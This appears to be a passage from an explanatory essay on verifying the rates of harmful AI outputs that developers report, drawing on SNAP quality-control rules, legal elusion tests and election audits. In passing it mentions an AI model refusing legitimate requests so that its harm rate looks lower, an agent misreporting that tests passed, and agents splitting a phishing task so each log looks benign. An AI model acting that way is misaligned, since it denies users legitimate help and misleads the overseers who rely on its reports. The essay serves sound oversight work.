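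In the notation of the SNAP rules, that is X − (x − y), or y + (X − x), which is the SNAP formula with b fixed at 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator for averages is the "difference estimator" of survey statistics. They extend the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

USDA rechecks cases from within the state's sample, while prediction-powered inference in its basic form uses two separate samples, one with human labels and one without. This difference hardly affects the result when the human-labelled sample is much smaller than the other.

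Fixing b at 1 can increase the standard error if the model is bad at the task. The classifier in the earlier example flags 1,090 replies in a million when only 100 are harmful. Its 1,000 false alarms and 10 misses give 1,010 disagreements with a perfect verifier, about ten times the number of harmful replies. With b at 1, the standard error is about three times what the verifier would get by ignoring the classifier.

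A later version of the method avoids this with an adjustable weight, λ, which has the same role as b. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives this version and notes that it stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the model's predictions are biased. Setting λ to 0 uses only the human labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. A well-chosen λ guarantees that the variance is no larger than with human labels alone.

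For the classifier above, the best weight is about 0.08, which makes the standard error only about 4% smaller than with no classifier. The classifier catches nine harmful replies in ten, but a random subsample contains so few of its flags that the verifier learns little from them. It is much more useful for deciding which cases to recheck.

### Correcting a language model's verdicts

Many organisations now use a large language model as the first reviewer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for more than a year at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. It estimates the share of views that went to content violating a given policy. The language model made labelling about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than human review alone, and the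 team considers the quality comparable.

The team also found that false alarms distort low rates far more than misses do. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless content nearly doubles the measured rate, while missing a tenth of the violations lowers it by only a tenth of the true rate.

Their correction uses the model's error rates instead of case-by-case differences:

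true rate = (measured rate − f)/(r − f)

Here f is the share of harmless cases that the model wrongly flags and r is the share of harmful cases that it catches. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an equivalent formula for test scores assigned by a language model. It adds a confidence interval and a method for choosing which cases people should label to shorten it.

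For the classifier that flags 1,090 replies in a million, f is 0.1% and r is 90%. With these values, the formula corrects the reported 109 per 100,000 to the true 10. But if a verifier estimated f as 0.105%, the corrected rate would fall to 4.4 per 100,000, and an estimate of 0.11% would make it negative. Estimating f with a standard error of 0.005 percentage points would take about 400,000 harmless cases, so the correction can easily fail for the rarest harms.

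The correction can also fail if the error rates come from cases that don't represent real traffic. Textbook examples, for instance, might make a model look more accurate than it is. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate f and r from cases drawn by the same random procedure as the main sample. They normally show the uncorrected rate on their internal dashboards and apply the correction only when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between model and human labels grows large enough to look like a real trend. Pinterest keeps its rates for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can't check how well this works.

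Simulations can also test such corrections, but the rates they use can be far higher than those of rare harms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulates judges that are right 60% to 80% of the time, with 20 to 200 human labels and true rates from 10% to 90%. At the harassment rate that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4, 63.4 per 100,000, only about one in eight random samples of 200 replies would contain even one harmful reply. Good performance in the simulation would therefore be little evidence that a correction works at a rate that low.

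### When the recheck finds nothing

Suppose a verifier rechecks n random cases and finds no harmful ones. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the rate, because a higher rate would have produced at least one harmful case more than 95% of the time.

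If a recheck of 400 cases, the usual federal subsample for a large state, finds no harmful outputs, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 0.75%. To show that the rate is at most 0.01%, a verifier must check about 30,000 cases and find none that are harmful. Both figures assume that the verifier recognises every harmful case it sees.

Even 30,000 cases may be too few in practice, because a developer that meets the limit can still fail the test by chance. Suppose the true rate is 0.005%, half the limit. A random sample of 30,000 would contain 1.5 harmful cases on average, and only about 22% of samples would contain none. A single harmful case raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.016%, which exceeds the limit.

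A fairer test would use a larger sample and allow a few harmful cases. If the verifier reviewed about 195,000 cases and allowed up to 12 harmful ones, the developer in this example would pass roughly four times in five. A developer whose true rate was at the limit would still pass only about one time in twenty. But few verifiers could afford to have people read 195,000 conversations.

### Sampling flagged cases more heavily

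The verifier can do better by treating flagged and unflagged conversations as separate strata. Suppose a classifier flags 2,000 of 1,000,000 conversations. The developer reads those 2,000, judges 1,000 harmful, assumes the unflagged conversations are harmless, and reports a rate of 0.10%.

A verifier rechecks a random 500 of the flagged conversations and finds 275 harmful, or 55%. That implies 1,100 harmful conversations among the 2,000 flagged, with a margin of about 75 either way. The verifier also rechecks 3,000 of the 998,000 unflagged conversations and finds none harmful. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.1% of the unflagged conversations, or about 1,000, could still be harmful.

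The true total could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 1,100 to 2,100, or 0.11% to 0.21%. The recheck shows that the developer slightly undercounted the flagged conversations, but it can't rule out a true rate twice the reported one.

Without strata, the verifier would have learned less about the flagged conversations. A simple random sample of 3,500 from the million conversations would contain about 7 flagged ones and, if the true total of harmful conversations were 1,100, about 4 harmful ones. The estimate of that total would then have a standard error of about 560 conversations.

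A verifier that samples the strata at different rates must weight the results by the size of each stratum. Pooling the 3,500 rechecked conversations without weights would give a rate of 275/3,500, or 7.9%, more than 70 times the estimate of 0.11%. When a state uses a stratified sample, the SNAP rules (eCFR) likewise define y, X and x as averages weighted by the number of cases in each stratum.

Neyman allocation, a standard rule for dividing the recheck among strata, makes the number of cases sampled from each stratum proportional to the stratum's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its cases. If a share p of a stratum's cases is harmful, that standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p).

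In the example, the flagged stratum has a score of 2,000 × 0.497, or about 1,000. If 100 of the unflagged conversations are harmful, that stratum has a score of 998,000 × 0.01, or about 10,000. The rule would assign roughly 320 of the 3,500 rechecks to flagged conversations and the other 3,180 to unflagged ones. The unflagged stratum gets more rechecks because it is so large that it accounts for most of the uncertainty, even though its rate of harm is far lower.

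The verifier needs a rough idea of the unflagged rate to plan the sample that will estimate it. A small pilot helps, but it will often find no harmful cases. Treating the unflagged rate as zero would then be a mistake, because the plan would assign no further rechecks to that stratum. It is safer to plan with the highest rate that the pilot can't rule out.

A verifier can also give each case its own chance of selection instead of using a few strata. Dobi and colleagues base this chance on a piece of content's view count and its risk score from a classifier. They weight each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so heavy sampling of risky content doesn't inflate the rate. A small constant in the formula gives even the safest-looking content some chance of selection.

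Sampling too heavily from high scores can make the estimate less precise. A harmful item with a low score will then rarely appear in the sample, and when one does, its large weight will dominate the estimate, as one expensive case dominated Rhode Island's. The Pinterest team checks for this with the *effective sample size*, a rough measure of how many equally weighted cases would give the same precision. In their simulations, relying moderately on the risk score worked well, but relying on it heavily reduced precision sharply.

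### Testing the unflagged pile

Lawyers face a similar problem when a lawsuit requires them to search millions of documents. Software sorts the documents into a pile that is probably relevant and a pile to discard, and the other side wants to know what was discarded by mistake. In a common check called an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample from the discard pile to estimate its *elusion rate*, the share of documents in that pile that are relevant.

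A classifier can have a low elusion rate and still miss a large share of harmful conversations. In the AI example, the recheck of 3,000 unflagged conversations puts an upper bound of 0.1% on the elusion rate. But 0.1% of the 998,000 unflagged conversations is about 1,000 missed harmful conversations, compared with 1,100 found among those flagged. The classifier might therefore be catching only 52% of the harmful conversations.

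The share of all harmful conversations that the classifier missed is a better measure. To show that it missed no more than about 100, the verifier would need to review some 30,000 unflagged conversations and find none harmful. If the original 3,000 included one harmful conversation, it would represent about 333 others, and the upper bound on the number missed would rise from about 1,000 to nearly 1,600.

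Rechecking conversations that the classifier almost flagged is useful because most of its misses are probably there, but the resulting estimate covers only that group. Suppose the verifier takes the 20,000 unflagged conversations with the highest risk scores, rechecks 1,500 of them and finds 15 harmful. That implies about 200 missed conversations among the 20,000.

But if the verifier can recheck only 3,000 unflagged conversations in total, that leaves 1,500 rechecks for the other 978,000. Even if all 1,500 are clean, up to about 2,000 harmful conversations could remain there, twice as many as before. Searching near the threshold is a good way to find the classifier's mistakes, but the verifier also needs a random sample of the rest to put an upper limit on how many unexpected mistakes there could be.

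### Several conversations from one user

Conversations from the same user tend to resemble each other. Someone who asks for help harassing a colleague on Monday may well ask again on Tuesday. So if the verifier samples users and then reads several conversations from each, a user's later conversations add less new information than the first.

Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, which is 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of conversations read per user and r is the correlation between conversations from the same user. Suppose the verifier reads 10 conversations from each of 300 users and r is 0.2. The design effect is 2.8, so the 3,000 conversations give about as much information as 1,070 independent ones. If none is harmful, the upper bound is roughly 0.28%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent conversations.

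If the verifier instead draws 3,000 conversations at random from the complete log, the ordinary calculation is valid for the rate in that log, even if a few users account for most of the harm. That concentration still matters for a claim about next month's rate. If 400 of the 1,100 harmful conversations came from one person, the rate could fall by more than a third just because that person stopped using the product.

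## What can be sampled when nobody has a full list of cases?

The formulas for correcting a rate require the verifier to draw cases at random from a full list. A state has such a list for SNAP because it knows which households it paid. An AI developer may have deleted some conversations and promised customers not to read others. It never receives the conversations that people have with a downloaded model on their own computers.

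Even SNAP needs detailed rules to define its list of cases. According to the eCFR, states keep two sampling frames. One lists the households that the state approved and paid for the month. The other lists decisions to reject an application or to suspend or end benefits, so a household rejected twice in a month appears twice.

For paid households, the state can start from its list of approved households or from its payment records. The list misses any household the state pays after compiling it, so the state must add these in a supplement. Payment records can miss households whose whole benefit the state kept to recover an earlier overpayment, and the state must include these too.

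The rules exclude households that received disaster benefits, are appealing a cut, or are under investigation for an intentional violation, and households whose members have all died or left the state. The national error rate USDA announces each year therefore doesn't cover them.

Some of these exclusions hardly matter, but households under investigation probably have more errors than average. If 2% of benefits went to excluded households and 40% of that money was paid incorrectly, a measured error rate of 10% among the remaining households would rise to 10.6% when all households were included.

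States have also tried to narrow the population after the fact. APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, asked in *Request for Adjustment to FY 2025 SNAP QC Sample* that all October and November 2025 cases be removed from the fiscal 2026 sample. It argued that a government shutdown and late federal guidance had disrupted benefits in those months.

That is a reasonable complaint, but if the request were granted, the annual rate would no longer cover the full year. If a state's error rate was 15% in those two months and 9.5% in the other ten, its rate would be about 10.4% for the full year and 9.5% without the two months. Excluding them would reduce what the state owes under the new cost-sharing law from 15% of its benefits to 10%.

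### Wrongful denials

Wrongful denials, which the payment error rate doesn't count, can cost families a lot. Suppose a state pays 300,000 households an average of $337 a month and wrongly rejects 3,000 others that qualify for the same amount. The state withholds about $1 million a month, equal to 1% of the benefits it pays. Its payment error rate might even fall if the rejected families have complicated incomes that caseworkers often get wrong.

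To measure the separate error rate for denials, reviewers work mainly from the case file. Under eCFR's *§ 275.13 Review of negative cases*, they mark a denial invalid if they can't confirm the specific reason in the state's notice. Denying a family with too much income to qualify would therefore count as an error if the state had wrongly cited missing paperwork.

The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* gives goals of 6% for the payment error rate and 1% for the error rate on denials and closures. The second goal is ambitious because nearly half of such decisions nationwide failed review in fiscal 2023.

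For an AI model, the nearest equivalent of a wrongful denial is refusing a legitimate request. A developer can lower its rate of harmful outputs by making the model refuse more often. Readers won't see how this hurts users unless the written standard counts wrongful refusals as harmful or the developer publishes a separate rate for them.

### Cases that reviewers can't finish

Besides banning substitutes, SNAP restricts how a state can drop cases when it has drawn too many. The state must choose which to drop at random from all the cases it drew, including those that reviewers couldn't finish. Otherwise it could drop the difficult ones.

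If a household refuses to cooperate and the reviewer can't finish without it, the case is *not completed*, which lowers the state's completion rate. A household that has left the state is *not subject to review* and is removed from the population. A household that can't be found can also be removed, but only if the reviewer has asked at least two likely sources for its address and the state has evidence that the household existed (eCFR).

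This classification can determine whether a state pays a surcharge. Suppose a state needs 1,020 cases, draws 1,100 and completes 1,000. If the other 100 are all classified as incomplete, its completion rate is 91%. If 80 of them are instead classified as not subject to review, the rate is 1,000/1,020, or just over 98%, and the state avoids the surcharge.

Federal reviewers can check whether states are leaving cases out improperly. In *Provisions To Improve the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program's Quality Control System* (2023), the Food and Nutrition Service, the USDA agency that runs SNAP, said it re-reviews every paid case that a state couldn't finish reviewing or classified as not subject to review.

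eCFR's *§ 275.23 Determination of State agency program performance* gives the full formula for a state that has to pay the surcharge:

r″ = r′ + 2(1 − C)S

Here r′ is the rate after the regression correction and r″ is the final rate. As before, C is the share of cases completed and S is the standard error.

Because the surcharge depends on S, a state that quadrupled its sample would roughly halve both, even if the same share of households refused to cooperate.

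In 2023, the Food and Nutrition Service proposed a much harsher rule that would have counted the whole benefit as an error whenever a state couldn't validate a case. The regulation still had the old formula in July 2026.

Suppose the state in the earlier example, which completes 84% of its cases, finds errors in 10% of the benefits it checks. The surcharge brings its rate to about 10.3%. If the missing households received average benefits, the proposed rule would give 24.4%, because it would add the entire missing 16% to the 8.4 points of error already found. If the missing cases contained no errors, the true rate would be 8.4%. Where the true rate falls between 8.4% and 24.4% can't be determined from the sample alone.

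### One set of logs, several rates

SNAP's rules at least settle what a case is. AI developers have to choose a unit themselves.

Suppose a developer's log for one week contains 40,000 replies, in 5,000 conversations with 1,000 users, and 60 replies are harmful. The table counts a conversation as affected if it contains at least one harmful reply, and a user as affected if they received at least one. The harmful replies come from 20 conversations with 8 users in the concentrated version, and from 60 conversations with 50 users in the scattered version.

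| Unit | Total in the log | Rate if harm is concentrated | Rate if harm is scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 40,000 | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Conversation | 5,000 | 0.40% | 1.20% |
| User | 1,000 | 0.80% | 5.00% |

Both versions have the same rate per reply, but one affects six times as many users. The rate per user is more useful to someone who wants to know how many people the problem reaches. A developer comparing two models on the same prompts might prefer the rate per reply. Publishing the counts for all three would take little work.

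Some denominators can change while the amount of harm stays the same. If a redesign made the model give two short replies where it used to give one long one, the log would grow from 40,000 replies to 80,000. If 60 replies were still harmful, the rate per reply would halve.

A rate per user also depends on the period it covers. If 8 of the same 1,000 users are affected each week, the rate over four weeks could be anything from 0.8%, if they are always the same 8 people, to 3.2%, if they are different people each week.

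How the developer samples replies can also change the rate. Williams and colleagues judged only the last reply in each conversation, so a conversation with 50 replies counts the same as one with two.

A log might contain 900 conversations with two harmless replies each and 100 conversations with 50 replies each, with 2% of the replies in the longer conversations being harmful. In total, 100 of the 6,800 replies would be harmful, or about 1.5%. A verifier who judged only the last reply of each conversation would find about 2 harmful replies in 1,000, or 0.2%. The verifier could correct for this by picking a random reply from each conversation and weighting it by the number of replies in that conversation. Weighting wouldn't work with last replies alone, because earlier replies would have no chance of being selected.

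### Harm that no single reply contains

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, across a dozen turns, where a named woman works, when her shift ends, what car she drives and where she parks. A reviewer who sees one reply at a time might find that each meets a harassment standard, but together the replies could help someone stalk her.

Judging whole conversations would catch a harmful pattern across several questions, unless the user spread the questions over several days. Each case would then have to include everything one user did in a week, and even that could miss the pattern if the user had several accounts.

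The same difficulty arises when several AI agents share a task. One agent might collect the email addresses of a company's employees, another might write a message that appears to come from their bank, and another might send it. Each agent's log could look like ordinary office work. The reviewer would need to see the whole task, which is possible only if the developer's systems attach a common identifier to all the runs that began with the same request.

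Larger cases take longer to read, so the verifier can check fewer of them. A verifier with time to read 3,000 randomly chosen replies could read 60 conversations of 50 replies each. If the verifier finds no harm, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.1% of replies when sampling replies, compared with about 5% of conversations when sampling conversations. A verifier might therefore use single replies for the main estimate and read a smaller sample of whole conversations and tasks to look for harm that builds up.

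### Traffic outside the log

Conversations can be missing from a developer's log for different reasons, and the reason affects what a verifier can do. If a user deletes a chat, the text may be gone, but the developer might still have a count of the replies. A business customer's conversations may exist but be off limits under its contract. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer may not even know that a conversation took place.

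Retention terms vary between products and contracts, and companies revise them. The verifier needs to know which terms applied when the conversations took place, because those terms determine what it can still read. By contrast, SNAP has a common rule for states, and as of March 2021, eCFR's *E 1. FNS 275 regulations* required them to keep their sampling frames, sample lists and review records for three years.

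A developer could start by publishing which products, dates and types of conversation its rate covers, and what the rate leaves out and why. States do much the same for SNAP in a sampling plan, which USDA must approve. The plan describes the source, accuracy and completeness of the list from which cases are sampled.

The statement would be more useful if it also gave the share of traffic outside the frame. A developer can often count replies that it isn't allowed to read, because its own servers sent them. The share should be measured in the same unit as the reported rate. For example, if business customers are 5% of users but receive 40% of replies, a frame that excludes them covers 95% of users but only 60% of replies.

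A sampling frame can also include entries from outside the target population. If a log of 100,000 conversations includes 100 harmful ones, the rate is 0.1%. Adding 100,000 harmless automated tests would lower it to 0.05%, so a verifier should also look for such entries.

### How much the missing traffic could matter

Once the developer publishes the share of traffic outside the frame, anyone can calculate the possible range of the overall rate:

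overall rate = c × f + (1 − c) × m

Here c is the share of traffic in the frame, f is the rate of harmful outputs inside it, and m is the unknown rate outside it.

If the frame covers 80% of traffic and 0.1% of that traffic is harmful, the frame contributes 0.08 percentage points to the overall rate. The overall rate is therefore 0.08% if nothing outside the frame is harmful, and 20.08% if everything outside it is. The higher figure is implausible, but ruling it out requires evidence from outside the log.

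Assuming a limit on the harmful rate in the missing traffic narrows the range. If that rate is at most 1%, ten times the rate in the frame, the overall rate is at most 0.08% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28%. The table shows how the range changes with coverage when 0.1% of the traffic in the frame is harmful.

| Share of traffic in the frame | Lowest possible rate | Highest if missing traffic is at most ten times worse | Highest possible rate |
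|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 0.28% | 20.08% |
| 95% | 0.095% | 0.145% | 5.095% |
| 99% | 0.099% | 0.109% | 1.099% |

These ranges treat the 0.1% as exact, so sampling error would widen them.

The factor of ten needs evidence. Temporary chats may well be worse than average, while a company's accounting software may produce almost nothing harmful. Instead of guessing, a developer can calculate how bad the missing traffic would have to be to change its conclusion. With 80% coverage, the overall rate would pass 0.2% only if more than 0.6% of the missing traffic were harmful, six times the rate in the frame.

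A small sample of the missing traffic would help far more than an assumption. If a verifier got permission to read 3,000 random conversations from outside the frame and found none harmful, the 3/n rule would put the rate there at no more than about 0.1%. The overall rate would then be at most about 0.1%, down from 20.08%. The sample would have to be random, because business customers who volunteer their conversations may be more careful than those who decline.

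### Fixing the log before the draw

To stop a developer from altering the sampled cases, a verifier can have it lock its records before anyone knows which cases will be sampled. Election officials do the same before ballot audits.

Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), counties that compare individual ballots with the machine's reading of them upload two files on the tenth day after an election. The first is the ballot manifest, which lists where the ballots are stored and how many are in each batch. The second contains the machine's reading of each ballot. The county also uploads a hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. On the thirteenth day, officials hold a public meeting to generate the random number that determines the sample.

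An AI developer could prepare a file with one row per conversation, containing an identifier, a hash of the text and the verdict from the first review. The developer would give the verifier a hash of the whole file before the sample is drawn. The file must include the verdicts because the verifier is checking them. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) makes the same point about elections, where an audit of individual ballots requires the voting system to commit to its reading of each one.

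This could work even where users have a right to delete their chats. The developer would erase the conversation's text but keep its row in the list, so a verifier who drew that row would see that the conversation was missing.

A file can be incomplete even if its hash shows that it hasn't changed. Colorado counties must therefore keep the ballot manifest independently of the voting system and check that it lists as many ballot cards as the machine recorded. For AI, the equivalent would be a count of replies kept by a system that the team reporting the harm rate doesn't control.

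The draw needs a starting number, or *seed*, that nobody can choose. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) suggests rolling about 20 ten-sided dice to produce one. Software then turns the seed into as many numbers as the sample requires, and anyone with the seed and the list can repeat the draw.

Georgia did this in May 2026 with twenty participants, who each rolled one digit (Homan, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month’s election*, 2026). In Pennsylvania, ten employees of the department that oversees elections took turns rolling the dice on a livestream (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election*, 2026).

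Sharing out the rolls limits cheating, because even someone who rolled last and could control the die would have only ten seeds to choose from. Georgia's arrangement probably suits AI better than Pennsylvania's, because the developer, the verifier and outside groups could each roll some of the digits.

### Complaints as a second list

Complaints and incident reports can reveal harmful conversations that the log doesn't contain. They can't give a harm rate by themselves, because most people never complain and nobody knows how many conversations the complainers represent. But reviewers can use them to check the log for gaps. If they confirm 200 complaints and find only 150 of those conversations in the log, the log is missing a quarter of the confirmed cases. The 50 missing conversations may also show which products the log leaves out.

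With two lists of harmful outputs, a verifier can try to estimate how many are missing from both. The method, *capture–recapture*, comes from counting wild animals. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later count the marked fish in a second catch. If few fish in the second catch are marked, the population must be much larger than the first catch.

Suppose the developer's review of its log identifies 300 harmful conversations, users report 100, and 30 are on both lists. The review caught 30% of the conversations that users reported. If it also caught 30% of all harmful conversations, there were 300/0.3 = 1,000 in total. The two lists contain 370 different conversations, so about 630 would be on neither. The 95% interval for the total is very roughly 700 to 1,250, accounting only for chance.

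The estimate assumes that both lists cover the same period and population and use the same standard, and that the verifier can recognise when two entries describe the same conversation. If the verifier missed 10 of the 30 matches because of poor records, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500.

The least plausible assumption is that a conversation on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. Blatant harm is easier for both reviewers and users to notice. Suppose there are 1,000 blatant cases and 1,000 subtle ones. The developer's review catches 50% of the blatant cases and 10% of the subtle ones, while users report 20% and 2%. The lists contain 600 and 220 cases, with about 102 on both. The method would estimate about 1,300 cases when there are actually 2,000.

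The estimate can also be too high if users complain mainly about products that the log leaves out, because the lists will then overlap too little. People who wanted the harmful output will rarely report it. A third list, perhaps from an outside hotline, would let statisticians test for some of these patterns, but it couldn't rule them all out. Capture–recapture seems more useful as a warning that a log misses a lot of harm than as a source for a published rate.

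### Counting missing cases in the least favourable way

Elections have the same problem when ballots go missing. A *risk-limiting audit* checks a random sample of paper ballots and leads to a full hand count unless the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won. The auditors pick a random number and find the matching ballot using the manifest, which lists how many ballots each box should hold. The number might point to the 142nd ballot in a box that holds only 140.

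Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, proposed treating a missing ballot as if it showed whatever would most weaken the evidence for the reported winner. They proved that this keeps the risk of confirming a wrong result within the audit's stated limit. Auditors have to do this only for the missing ballots they draw, and don't need to know how many are missing overall. They do need an upper bound on the number of ballots cast, which they can get by counting voters' signatures at polling places.

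For example, suppose a manifest lists 22,371 ballots and officials are sure that voters cast no more than 24,000. The auditors draw numbers from 1 to 24,000 and count any number above 22,371 against the winner. In a sample of 500, about 34 numbers would be above 22,371. If all 1,629 possible missing ballots went to the only opponent, a candidate with 60% of the listed ballots would still have about 56%, but a candidate with 52% would fall to 48.5%. When missing ballots could change the outcome, Bañuelos and Stark recommend an investigation and a full check of the manifest.

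The rule works less well for conversations that are missing from a developer's log. If the log covers 80% of traffic, about 200 of every 1,000 draws would land on a missing conversation and count as harmful. The result would be close to the upper limit of 20.08%, which is valid but not very informative. An election with a ten-point margin can tolerate a few missing ballots in every hundred. But if a log shows a harm rate of 0.08%, reviewers can confirm that the true rate is below 0.1% only if no more than about one conversation in 5,000 is missing.

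Election officials can also fall back on counting all the paper by hand. There is no equivalent for conversations that the developer never kept.

The rule works better for conversations that were in the log when the developer finalized it but that the developer can't produce when the verifier draws them. *MERGE* (2024) uses it for a similar problem, ballots that officials have on record but whose paper copies are delayed or lost in the post. Counting missing conversations as harmful means a developer can't lower its rate by losing a harmful one. If it failed to produce 3 of 1,000 conversations, the rule would add 0.3 percentage points to its rate.

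Counting the three missing conversations as harmful would be unfair to an honest developer if users had deleted them, because a true rate of 0.1% would appear to be about 0.4%. The verifier could publish the rate both with and without the missing conversations and explain why each one is missing.

For open-weight models, the rule fails because nobody has an upper bound on the number of conversations. Download counts don't provide one, since a single copy can serve one person or a million. Bañuelos and Stark concede that their method doesn't help without an upper bound and doubt that any method could. A developer can report a harm rate for the copies it runs itself, but it would need other companies' logs to report one for the copies they run.

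## What makes a second review a real check?

Even with a complete log, a re-review is of little use if the verifier repeats the first reviewer's mistakes. How many of those mistakes the verifier finds depends on the evidence it reads and the method it uses.

### Reading the file or judging afresh

A verifier can check that the first reviewer's conclusion follows from the reviewer's file, or go back to the original evidence and judge the case from scratch.

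Federal SNAP reviewers, who work mainly from the state's file, can find a misapplied rule or an arithmetic mistake. The file won't show a second job that the household never mentioned, or that the state reviewer made up an interview. A new interview might reveal both, but it costs more and can add errors, because people forget what they earned months earlier.

For AI, the transcript is the original evidence and doesn't deteriorate, so judging afresh is easier. The developer could still hand over only its grader's notes. Suppose a note reads "user asks about medication doses, model gives general information". A verifier who saw only the note would pass the case, but the full conversation might show that, twenty messages earlier, the user had talked about wanting to die. Similarly, OpenAI says it makes ChatGPT consider context because signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in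 ordinary conversation.

Some cases can't be checked from the transcript alone. If an agent reports that it ran the tests and they all passed, the verifier needs the log of commands to check this. Neither kind of review will find a fault in the standard itself. If the policy permits translating hateful text, the translation will pass both.

A fresh reading of the same replies can change the conclusion. In a joint exercise with Anthropic, a rival developer, OpenAI (2025) tested both companies' models on 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. Its automated grader scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 slightly below OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI staff then read many of the replies and concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors.

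The grader tended to mistake a tactful refusal for compliance. In one case, a landlord wanted a polite way to turn away families and disabled people. The grader passed Sonnet 4's blunt refusal but failed Opus 4's reply, which listed lawful ways to screen tenants. OpenAI's finding is more credible because it favoured a competitor. But OpenAI describes reviewing "a large selection of errors", and if these were mostly replies that the grader had failed, the review would have missed harmful replies that the grader passed.

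### What the reviewers need

Reviewers need one written standard, with examples that someone has already judged. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages. One item was how clearly the reply explained the AI's limits. On this item, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies 2 out of 5 because they didn't remind the user that they came from an AI, not a professional. A second psychiatrist was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help. The first gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the second gave a 4.

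Jafari and colleagues argue that better measurement can't resolve such disagreements, because they reflect different philosophies of care. That is probably true of disagreements about what makes a good reply, but a verifier only has to decide whether a reply breaks the developer's published standard. A standard that ruled on an example, such as a reply that recommends a therapist without mentioning that it comes from an AI, would have settled much of this dispute. Readers could then criticise the standard separately from whether the rate is correct.

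The verifier shouldn't know the first judgement, since a reviewer who knows that the developer judged a conversation harmless may read it less carefully. Federal SNAP reviewers do know the first judgement, because they work from the state reviewer's records. The verifier must also receive flagged and unflagged conversations shuffled together, because a batch of only flagged ones would reveal the first judgement.

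A reviewer should also have no stake in the result. A firm that hopes the developer will renew its contract has a reason to judge doubtful outputs harmless, and one that gains publicity from scandals has a reason to judge them harmful.

Organisers can test whether reviewers are paying attention by mixing conversations already known to be harmful into the sample. If only one conversation in 2,000 is harmful, a reviewer could otherwise read for days without seeing one, and a clean result might only mean that the reviewer had started to skim. If the organisers plant 20 harmful conversations and the reviewers catch them all, the reviewers probably catch at least 86% of such cases (the 95% lower bound). If they catch only 12, a clean result is much weaker evidence that the sample contains no harm. The organisers must remove the planted cases before calculating the rate. They should also make them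 as subtle as real harm, or the test will overstate how much real harm the reviewers catch.

A quiz is a weaker version of the same idea. It can show that people understand the standard, but they know they're being tested. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), hired labellers had to pass a quiz of 10 pre-labelled examples before starting work. The researchers later checked 90 of the labelling assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

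Finally, the verifier needs a rule for settling disagreements. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, and used the majority rating. Of the 450 results, 336 were unanimous and one split three ways, so they used the psychologist's rating for that one.

An appeals process can bias the rate even if the arbitrator is fair. In SNAP, only the state can request arbitration. Suppose that only the AI developer could appeal, and a verifier found 10 harmful conversations that the developer had passed and 10 harmless ones that it had flagged. These errors cancel out, so the rate shouldn't change. But the developer would appeal only the first 10, and if it won three of those appeals, its rate would fall. A fairer process would send all 20 to a third reader who doesn't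 know who gave which verdict. The third reader should also get a random sample of the cases on which the first two reviewers agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

### Why 99% agreement can mean nothing

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two reviewers give the same verdict, which is nearly always high when harm is rare. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for the agreement expected by chance:

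κ = (A − E)/(1 − E)

Here A is the observed agreement, and E is the agreement expected if each reviewer had flagged as many cases as they actually did, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In each row of this table, a developer and a verifier judged the same 10,000 conversations.

| Flagged by developer | Flagged by verifier | Flagged by both | Raw agreement | Kappa |
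|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 99% | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 99% | −0.01 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 99% | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 99% | 0.94 |

In the first row, the developer passed everything and still agreed with the verifier 99% of the time.

Kappa has a weakness too, because it falls as harm becomes rarer even if the reviewers are just as good. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of harmful cases and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If 10% of cases are harmful, their kappa is about 0.88. If 0.05% are harmful, it is about 0.28, although their raw agreement has risen from 98.0% to 99.8%. Kappa falls because most of their flags are now false alarms, and the two reviewers rarely flag the same harmless case.

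A low kappa doesn't prove the reviewers are careless. The verifier should publish how many cases both reviewers flagged, how many each flagged alone, and how many neither flagged. Anyone can calculate the other measures of agreement from those counts.

### How far experts agree

OpenAI described the 71% to 77% agreement among its clinicians as fair reliability. How far that agreement exceeds chance depends on how often the clinicians called a reply undesirable. If they did so half the time, the range corresponds to kappas of about 0.42 to 0.54. If they did so a fifth of the time, the kappas would be only about 0.09 to 0.28.

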